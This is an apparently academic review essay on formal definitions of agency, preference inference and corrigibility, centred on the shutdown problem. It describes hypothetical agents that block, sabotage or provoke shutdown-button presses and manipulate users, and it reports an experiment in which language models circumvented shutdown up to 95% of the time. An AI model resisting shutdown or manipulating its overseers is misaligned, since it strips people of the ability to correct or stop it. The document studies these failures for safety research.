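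The paper's main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, and it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. In a second case, the ice is changed so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials. Choosing right now gets it the cheese with probability only 0.3, while choosing left does so with probability 0.7. Under the paper's definition, the mouse is an agent if it switches to left.

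The same test for a thermostat is to replace the heater with a cooler. The thermostat would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which the training process adapts but the finished policy does not.

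By this standard, some chess programs are agents and others aren't. Suppose we change the rules so that the player who is checkmated wins. A program that takes the rules as data and searches through possible moves will play differently once it has the new rules. A trained network that maps each position directly to a move will keep playing to checkmate its opponent. Orseau and colleagues mention a network of this kind, the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without any search, as a system that strongly invites the intentional stance. The test is harder to apply to current language models, because they may adapt without further training when we tell them about a change.

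Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system from experiments on it. They assume, among other things, that agents always choose optimally, that the experimenter can change how any part of the system works, and that nothing except an agent's decisions adapts for the sake of its effects. This last assumption presupposes the disputed definition. Someone who thinks that evolution adapts without being an agent would accept the proof but reject the assumption. Another assumption rules out two agents with the same goal. If a robot and a person both pursue the person's goal, the procedure incorrectly identifies them as a single agent, which would be a problem in safety work.

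The definition is fruitful in Carnap's sense, because it exposed a problem in an earlier safety analysis. Tom Everitt, who is on the same team, had worked with several other researchers to propose a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user. They argued that it would have no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from records of past users. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, the records would differ, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore influences people in a goal-directed way by their test.

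### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Two years later, two of the same researchers helped write *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which replaced this definition. The paper criticises the procedure because someone has to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice. We can describe the same mouse with or without these variables, and the procedure finds an agent only if we include them. No theorem had turned out to be false. The paper keeps Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction, but gives a score instead of a yes or no.

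The score measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. Let π be the system's policy and U the utility function that describes the goal. Then

MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum covers all the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options in each. The predictions q come from assuming that the system pursues U with some level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, q gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β represents competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice.

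Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes there 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 80%. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and one that chooses a side at random has a MEG of 0.

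MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties they wanted the measure to have. The score doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities. It is zero if the system cannot affect the goal, and it has a maximum that a uniquely optimal policy reaches. They also show that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. Researchers can therefore look for evidence of long-term goals without waiting to see long-term outcomes. Each of these proofs takes only a few lines.

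The results are less convincing. A thermostat that chooses correctly between "on" and "off" each time it measures the temperature scores ln 2 = 0.69 per decision, or 139 over 200 decisions. A chess program that chooses among 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns can score at most 40 × ln 30 = 136. The thermostat could therefore score higher than a perfect chess program. This makes sense if the score is an amount of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, because a longer record gives more evidence. But it isn't what most people mean by being more goal-directed. The rock also remains a problem. If we treat its size as a decision among eight sizes, the rock that blocks the pipe scores ln 8 = 2.08, three times as much as the perfect mouse.

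In one experiment, researchers scored an optimal policy while enlarging its goal region at the edge of a grid. The score fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, because more policies succeed when the target is larger. But when the researchers searched for the goal that best explained the policy's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fitted a narrower goal.

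The measure also requires choosing which variables the goals may refer to. If they may refer to a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

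Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that judging whether a system is an agent unavoidably depends on prior choices. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses. Whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

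The thermostat's boundary could enclose only the box on the wall or the heater too. Whether it causes its own actions depends on which variables we put in the causal model. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has a goal if "set the room to 20°" counts as one, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule counts. The same is true of a chess program with a fixed rule for each position.

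Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave the exact definition of a frame, and the proof, to future work. A prover could help once the definition exists, but the proof would probably be easy, because it needs only one system and two frames that give different verdicts. The mouse with and without mechanism variables is nearly such a case already. It is harder to say which frames are good. Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice arbitrary, but their argument shows only that we must choose a frame, and some frames may still be much better than others. They themselves suggest that predictive power, as in Dennett's account, could guide the choice.

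*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that inferring agency only from behaviour is circular, because behaviour then becomes the standard for agency, and recommends examining internal mechanisms. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that an autonomous system's most basic goal is to keep itself in existence, whereas a machine gets its goal from its designer. Neither a thermostat nor a chess program has a goal in this sense. This definition may suit biologists, but it suits safety engineers badly. In the attack on Hugging Face that Levine describes, another AI agent gave the attackers their goal, and the site's owners had the same problem they would have had if the attackers had formed it themselves.

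*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) is for people who build software. Its working definition excludes a robot on a preset path, because someone fixed its course in advance. A thermostat with one fixed rule would presumably be excluded for the same reason, while a chess program that searches for its moves during the game would qualify. The paper presents its definition as a conceptual breakdown and leaves a formal model for later, so there is again nothing to prove yet. Levine outlines two formal starting points, which treat an agent as maximising expected utility or as an active predictor. He thinks the two share an underlying mathematical structure.

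### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

Even if we agree that something is an agent, we may not be able to tell what it wants. For example, MacDermott and colleagues' score gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as one that always finds it. They mention that adding a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance would fix this, but doing so relies on an assumption that behaviour alone cannot justify.

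Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π wants to find the R and p behind it, and a pair fits if p(R) = π.

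Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

For example, suppose a woman always picks tea over coffee. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | As well as possible |
| To avoid tea | As badly as possible |
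| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit of taking tea |
| To do whatever she in fact does | The best immediate option |
| Not to do whatever she in fact does | The worst immediate option |

More observation won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If she refuses money to take coffee, she may dislike coffee, or she may want both the coffee and the money but always choose as badly as possible. Asking her what she likes won't help either, because answering is also an action, and a person who does everything badly would give the wrong answer.

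The ambiguity matters when a machine has to serve her. If it brings tea and she wanted coffee, it has made the worst choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses half as much on average, whichever drink she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann take a theorem from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues that shows no strategy can guarantee a better result. Whatever the machine does, it loses at least half the maximum possible loss under some reward function.

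Results of this kind usually go away if we prefer simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. Scientists reject countless strange theories that fit their data because a simpler one fits as well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and show that it doesn't help here:

1. From any pair (p, R) that fits, we can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a few bits.
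2. From the policy, we can construct each of the last three explanations in the table with a short program. For the fixed habit, we take π as the planner's only output and set all rewards to zero. So the K of each of these explanations is at most K(π) plus a few bits.
3. Each of them is therefore at most a few bits longer than any other explanation that fits, including the true one.

We can also reverse the goal by adding only a few bits. If a planner and reward function fit the agent's behavior, we get another pair that fits by negating the rewards and making the planner negate them again. So we can't use Occam's razor to distinguish wanting tea from wanting to avoid it. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single 0 stands for the true explanation, but they would have to know that explanation already.

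Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation we would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would count against it. To explain a real person's choices exactly, we would need to specify the size of each of their biases. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when the questions come in a different order.

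The paper argues for this part as a conjecture but doesn't prove it. According to the paper, a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation would probably solve the problem, since we could then search for the explanation that best satisfies it. The theorems have short proofs, but nobody can try to prove the conjecture formally until that definition exists. The problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on the conjecture, since it remains even if the reasonable explanation is simple.

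### What else we need to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information "normative assumptions" and compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People must share some of these assumptions, since they judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree.

Some of these assumptions can apply to any system, not only to humans. We could assume that systems do better than chance at getting what they want, which would favour tea in our example and the cheese-seeking interpretation of the mouse. Researchers often make a similar assumption, that the more a person values an option, the more likely they are to choose it. This applies to mice and programs too, but it treats every repeated mistake as a preference. If the woman takes the first drink on every menu out of laziness, an observer who relies on this assumption will conclude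 that she likes whatever comes first. To separate her preferences from her laziness, the observer needs to know how people go wrong, and probably which departures from a plan people count as mistakes.

The theorem applies to any policy, including a chess program's, but it is less of a problem for a program that engineers wrote, because they can see that it scores positions and picks the move with the highest score. They don't have to infer this from its moves. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who has to call or fold against Bob. Bob would win only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. Both explanations fit her call, but if she were a program,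 we could read its code to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when they are high or when they are low.

That works only if a variable named "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. We can usually check this in a hand-written program. But nobody has labelled the variables in a brain or a trained neural network, so knowing how engineers trained a network is much less useful than having designed its reasoning.

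The purpose of the inference matters too. "It wants to win and is good at it" and "it wants to lose and is bad at it" predict the same chess moves, so an engineer who only has to predict the program can use either. The difference matters if the engineer improves the planner and keeps the goal, because a program that wanted to lose would then start losing. It matters most when a machine has to satisfy someone else's goal for them. So a definition of "goal" for predicting an AI may need only general assumptions, while finding out what its operators want probably needs assumptions about people.

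### Whether any concepts are missing

Even with these definitions, it is unclear whether researchers still lack a concept or only have to choose among the ones they have. *We are confused about agency*, a 2026 forum post, criticises the common saying in agent foundations that it takes as its title. The writer, who works in the field, thinks "confused" implies that the field lacks the right concepts, and is about 65% confident that this is false. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory have produced a large literature on agency with many concepts in common. The writer thinks this literature contains most of the necessary concepts, though it is hard for one person to learn it all. Agency may be like biological life, with some general principles and many different mechanisms, but no single elegant theory.

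The first reply rejects this description of the claim, arguing that the field has a framework, expected utility maximisation, but that its anomalies suggest a much better one exists. It adds that physicists before Einstein could also have said they had many accurate equations about space and time. The writer answers that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory of agents with limited computing power. Another participant argues that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal ones as the limits are removed. This requirement is sensible, but as the writer points out, it describes what a clean theory would look like without showing that there is one.

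Another reply uses the comparison with life against the post. Biologists before Darwin also had a large literature, and biologists in 1900 didn't know about gene regulatory networks, yet both groups could easily have believed that their concepts were sufficient. A large literature therefore proves little about whether a field has the concepts it needs. But this argument applies to every field at every time, so it can't show whether agency in particular lacks a concept.

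One participant in the thread feels no confusion about what an agent is and regards agents as a loose cluster of things that learn, plan and steer towards narrow targets. Another tests this view with a list of about twenty candidates. The first participant classes a rocket with automatic steering, a nematode worm and the company Amazon as agents, but not evolution, and calls the thermostat "a very weak agent, or not an agent". The rocket and the thermostat both correct errors by feedback, so a definition would help explain why the answers differ. But the first participant doesn't expect a precise definition to be possible or necessary for AI safety.

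Another commenter in the thread argues, much as Abel and colleagues do, that the separation between an agent and its surroundings exists only in our descriptions. The best reply is that the molecules in a chair hold together far more strongly than the chair holds to the floor, and any sufficiently detailed description has to include that difference. Similarly, far more information flows within one person's brain than between two people exchanging comments. If this is right, some boundaries are better than others for reasons that don't depend on us, although an observer still has to decide which differences matter.

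The definitions in this section partly support the post. They use existing tools such as Bayes' rule, causal models and entropy, and the proofs were short. But researchers had not agreed on how a definition should classify cases, which depends on what people want to use it for. The post's writer similarly recommends working on the particular confusions that matter for safety and no longer describing agency as a whole as confusing. One of the writer's examples is corrigibility, where it is still unclear what it would mean for one system to reliably let another correct it.

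## Corrigibility: what the formal attempts achieved

Corrigibility had a list of requirements from the start. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues said a corrigible AI at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too. They then narrowed the question to the shutdown problem, in which the only correction is a button that turns the agent off. They wanted a small, exact problem in which to study the larger one, and didn't expect anyone to fit real machines with such buttons.

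The agents in the paper maximise expected utility, so the task is to find a utility function with the right effects. Soares and colleagues set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. Any agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

### Making the agent indifferent

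"Corrigibility" models an agent that acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have written one utility function, U_N, for the task and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. U_N may contain mistakes. The obvious way to combine the two is to use U_S if the button is pressed and U_N otherwise.

Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth 1, and the programmers press the button half the time. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If it blocks the button, it finishes the task for certain and gets 10, so it blocks the button.

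Rewarding the agent more for shutting down creates the opposite problem. Let shutting down be worth c, and suppose that blocking the button lowers the agent's utility by 1. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + 0.5c, blocking it is worth 9, and pressing it is worth c. The agent blocks the button if c is below 8 and presses it if c is above 10. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist for any way of influencing the button that itself lowers the agent's utility. An agent that preferred shutdown but couldn't reach the button might do harm to make the programmers press it.

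Setting c to 10 works in this example, but only while the task is worth 10. If the agent's prospects improve and the task becomes worth 20, it will want to block the button again. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a more flexible approach. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would simply take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent and remove its motive. In the 2015 version, the agent receives a correction after a press, which depends on its first action a₁:

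f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

In the example, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 10, the same as blocking it. The agent still shuts down after a press, because it gets the 9 whatever it does next and shutting down adds 1. If the task becomes worth 20, the correction rises to 19.

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up any task value to change the probability of a press. The proof takes a few lines. The correction makes expected utility after a press equal to expected utility without one, so changing the probability of a press doesn't change the agent's expected utility.

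### What the correction breaks

The same proof implies that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose keeping the button working reduces the agent's utility by 0.1. If the agent maintains the button, it gets 9.9 without a press, and after a press the correction brings it up to 9.9. If it lets the button fail, it gets 10 without a press. After a press it can't shut down and U_S gives it 0, but the correction adds 10. Either way, the agent gains 0.1 by letting the button fail. A heavier penalty for failing to shut down wouldn't change this, because if U_S were −1,000, the correction would be 1,010. The utility function therefore violates requirement 4, since the agent also won't give up any utility to make the machines it builds obey the button.

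In another example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected value from watching the toss is 5. But it could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates requirement 3. In a more serious case, it might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

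Each counterexample needs only a line or two of arithmetic once somebody has thought of it. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as an example of a general pattern in which a naive formal objective turns out to reward behaviour nobody intended.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a repair called causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt (2023) analysed in *Human Control*. Taylor's agent evaluates its plan with the button fixed as unpressed, then with it fixed as pressed, and adds the two values, rather than conditioning on nobody pressing the button. Fixing the button has no effect on the coin, so the arm is useless. Maintaining the button now scores 9.9 + 1 = 10.9, while letting it fail scores 10 + 0 = 10, so the agent gives up 0.1 to maintain the button. Taylor solved both problems by changing the definition of the agent's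 objective, and the theorems about the old objective remained true.

### Including the human in the definition

Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep its operators informed, and people who don't know what an agent is doing may not know when to stop it. Carey and Everitt therefore define control as a joint property of the agent and a particular human. They write H = 0 for a request to shut down and S = 0 for the agent and everything it has built actually shutting down. Their definition has three parts:

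- *Obedience.* If we make the human request shutdown, the agent shuts down: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- *Vigilance.* The human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, shutting down has higher expected utility for them than carrying on.
- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level.

An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. The paper's main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose half of its users value the conversation at 1, half value it at −1, and all of them value shutdown at 0. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate its users and stops when they ask is worth 0.5 on average.

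Caution closes a loophole left by vigilance and obedience. Without it, a chatbot could take over a user's medication schedule, so that leaving it on is worth −5 to the user and switching it off is worth −100. A vigilant user would leave it on, and the chatbot would remain obedient because it was never told to shut down.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent keeps the human at or above the neutral level of 0 on average. Whenever carrying on would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down gives the human at least 0 on average.

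Exact definitions also made it possible to settle a question that had been raised informally. In 2020, Alex Turner suggested that people want corrigible systems because such systems don't obstruct them if they change their minds, and a commenter called Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive, as long as the change of mind doesn't make the human less vigilant. This only partly confirms Dennis's suggestion, because a non-obstructive agent can still lack caution.

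The theorem separates control from good results. A chatbot could trick its users into asking for the opposite of what they need, then do the opposite of what they ask. Its users would get what they need, but if they came to care only about the chatbot doing as they ask, it would fail them every time.

The definition doesn't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might not stop it, because the overall result is good. They also admit a larger problem. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who could write that function down could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

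In Carey and Everitt's algorithm, the agent maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. The proof that this agent is shutdown instructable is "immediate" from the definition, so the result depends mostly on how the term is defined. For utility indifference and causal indifference, they have to assume that an indifferent agent will leave the human vigilant, but whether it will is much of what a designer would want to know.

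### Theorems about which agents resist

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which properties of an agent make it interfere with the shutdown button. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proves three theorems that don't assume the agent has a utility function.

In the setting for the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

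The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and prefers more facts to fewer when two possible futures are equally long. It could find 0 to 5 facts in either a short future or a long one, which gives 36 short-long pairs. Thornley assumes completeness, meaning that the agent either prefers one option or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent between four facts in a short future and two in a long one, it must prefer five in a short future to two in a long one. It can therefore be indifferent between each long future and at most one short future. That leaves a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, so the agent often has a motive to interfere.

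The Third Theorem concerns patience. Thornley shows that, under similar assumptions, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. An agent doesn't need unusual patience to have that preference. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to interfere with their shutdown.

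Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem ignores the effect of asking the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street and still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent that cares what people want may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down. The request is also evidence that continuing to run could be disastrous. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

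This is a fair account of what the theorem proves, but a shutdown button matters most when the agent's concern for people has turned out wrong, so a designer can't rely on that concern to protect the button. In a 2015 example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist attempts to stop it drugging them.

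### Giving up completeness

Thornley meant the theorems as a guide, since an agent that leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their assumptions. He examined the assumptions and found none that was clearly both safe to drop and easy to train away. He later chose completeness as the assumption to drop. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown.

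Thornley's agents have a preference gap between a short life and a long one, meaning they can't rank the two. This is different from indifference. If you are indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar a year at one of them will make you prefer it. If you can't rank the jobs, the extra dollar may not change that.

Thornley argues that such an agent won't choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. A competent agent gives every possible shutdown time some probability whatever it does, so resisting only changes the probabilities, and usually requires giving something up. Similarly, if you have no preference among five flavours of ice cream, you won't pay the seller to bias the wheel that picks one. From this principle and the agent's missing preferences, Thornley proves "neutrality", meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

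His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip, then has a 90% chance of shutting down and a 10% chance of making 2 more before it does. If it resists, it makes none at first but has a 90% chance of staying on to make 2. The expected totals are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for allowing and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for resisting, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the two options separately at each length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip against 0 in the short case and 3 against 2 in the long one, so it allows shutdown even though it has the wrong goal.

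Neutrality alone doesn't make an agent useful. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or invest the money and earn $3 later, with a 1% chance of shutting down in between. Taking the dollar is better if the agent shuts down early and investing is better if it doesn't, so neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley adds a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up the value for each possible length of its run and ignores how likely each length is. If a dollar counts equally at each length, investing scores 3 (0 + 3) and taking the dollar scores 2 (1 + 1).

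This rule can also favour resistance. Suppose the paperclip agent would take successful resistance as evidence that it was powerful, and would then expect to make 10 paperclips in the long case. If paperclips count equally at each length, the rule now favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that succeeding with almost no effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt that would almost certainly fail. This reply is plausible, but it relies on a prediction about how agents will interpret evidence, which the theorems don't cover.

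Researchers have begun to test the training method, which reduces an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tried it on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. Thorstad reports that the trained agents chose almost evenly among the possible lengths and collected nearly as many coins as they could in each. The method therefore works on simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to language models, but a theorem about agents that never give anything up to resist shutdown applies to a language model only if training removes the model's preferences between lengths.

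Thorstad also objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful. In one grid world, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it presses a button that gives it three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect extra coins, while a neutral one chooses at random between the short and long games, however many coins the long one offers. Thornley could answer that this happens only because pressing the button is certain to change the game's length, and that such certainty never occurs outside a toy world. But a neutral agent in the real world still wouldn't spend a cent to avoid an accidental shutdown, even if its user would gladly pay. Thornley's design requires this, because it is meant to rule out agents that pay to stay on whenever they expect to be useful.

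### Corrigibility as the only goal or the highest one

Soares and colleagues had noticed a conflict between requirements 4 and 5. An agent pursuing its task has to decide how much effort to spend keeping the button working. It shouldn't spend as much as possible, because it might use all its resources checking the button repeatedly.

Max Harms's 2024 series of posts, *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, proposes removing the conflict by making corrigibility the AI's only goal. The AI would do ordinary tasks only because its principal, the person it serves, had asked for them. Harms informally describes such an AI as one that treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to give its principal the power to fix it. The series also offers a tentative formal measure, which Harms labelled "faux" corrigibility and later criticised as seriously flawed. The proposal is therefore mainly an argument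 about what to aim for, and "principal" and "power" still lack definitions that Harms would defend.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five utility functions, ranked from highest to lowest: deferring to humans, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Their weights differ so much that no gain on a lower function can make up for a loss on a higher one. For instance, if disobeying loses the agent 1,000 points and the task can add at most 10, the agent has nothing to gain by disobeying. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a simple off-switch game, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If designers have to learn the five functions from data, the proof puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation, which depends on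 how accurately they have learned them. Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide, for every agent that has been tampered with, whether it will ever violate corrigibility.

The ranking and the bound are exact, but designers still have to define "deferring" and "telling the truth". Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that penalising an agent for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading people that fall outside our definition of deception. Ranking truthfulness above the task strengthens the penalty but doesn't improve the definition.

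### New definitions with short proofs

All of these models give exact form to some words and leave part of their ordinary meaning behind.

| Term | How the models represent it | What stays informal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A probability of a press, or a rule for when a human makes a request | Who has the right to stop the agent |
| Press | An observation, or a variable with two values | What counts as a request in ordinary language |
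| Shut down | An action, a variable with two values, or the end of a trajectory | What to do about unfinished work and copies of the agent |
| Resist | An action that makes a press or an early shutdown less likely | Which of these actions are objectionable |
| Manipulate | Influencing the button at some cost, or leaving the human less than vigilant | Most deception, pressure and persuasion |

Soares and colleagues acknowledged the problems in the last two rows. Their formula counts an agent as manipulative if it works hard to make a new machine corrigible and this effort influences the button by reassuring the programmers, but nobody would call that manipulation. The formula also misses a real case of manipulation, the arm that presses the button after tails. Thornley likewise sees no simple formula for interfering with a button, since an agent could hide its behaviour, make threats, or build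 a decoy. He also describes an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of the button because the site is the most convenient, and leaves open whether this counts as resisting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents blocking a shutdown as setting one variable to 0, which makes the problem exact but doesn't distinguish a threat from a decoy.

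Even "press" is hard to define outside the formal models. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the figure fell to 2% or less for two of the three, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Some of the apparent resistance was probably confusion about what the researchers wanted.

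Most of the progress since 2010 has come from new definitions. Taylor repaired utility indifference by changing what the agent evaluates, Carey and Everitt added the human to the model, and Thornley changed the kind of preferences an agent has. The main proofs are mostly short, and I found no case in which researchers agreed on an exact statement about corrigibility and then waited years for a proof. The share of time spent on proofs, p, therefore looks small, although few people have worked on the problem.

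But the proofs also helped researchers find definitions. The theorem that an indifferent agent won't spend resources to influence the button also showed that it won't spend resources to maintain it. Thornley's Second Theorem, whose proof takes about a page, identified completeness as an assumption worth giving up. A prover could do more of this, for example by dropping each assumption in turn and checking whether the theorem still holds. That could raise s, the effect of instant proofs on the rest of the research, well above 1. But even with such a prover, Thornley would still have had to judge whether an agent without complete preferences could be useful, and whether its behaviour was what people wanted from a shutdown button.

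## Whether these concepts depend on what people mean and care about

To judge whether a shutdown button works as people want, a researcher has to know something about them. But researchers who argue over whether a definition "depends on humans" often have different kinds of knowledge about people in mind.

These concepts depend partly on what a researcher meant by a vague question. For example, a prover could give an answer about the six requirements for a measure of optimisation that is correct but useless. This dependence ends once someone writes down the exact statement they care about.

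A concept can also depend on how people divide up the world. Someone who tells a robot to leave the furniture alone has to convey which lumps of matter are furniture. That takes information about people's categories but very little about their wishes, and a mind might find many of the same categories by itself.

A concept can also depend on what people value. *Value-laden*, an article on alignment terms, gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer without important side effects. Most people won't care if the cure raises a thyroid hormone by 5%, but they will if it raises serotonin by 5% and changes the patient's mood. An AI could know all the biochemistry and still not know which change is important.

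We can separate values from categories by imagining that people's wishes change while everything else stays the same. If people cared about hormone levels for their own sake and didn't care about their mood, the thyroid change would be the important one, but a table would still be furniture.

A definition can also refer to a person's values without specifying them. Carey and Everitt define a vigilant human in terms of that human's utility function, and they proved theorems about this definition without knowing what anyone wants. Only someone who applies the definition to a real person has to specify that person's utility function.

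| Concept | Researcher's meaning | People's categories | People's values | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Yes | No | No | Sentences and proofs are exact already, and none of the seventeen requirements mentions people |
| Optimisation | Yes | No | No | Readers disagreed about whether to measure difficulty or usefulness, but the utility function can be anyone's |
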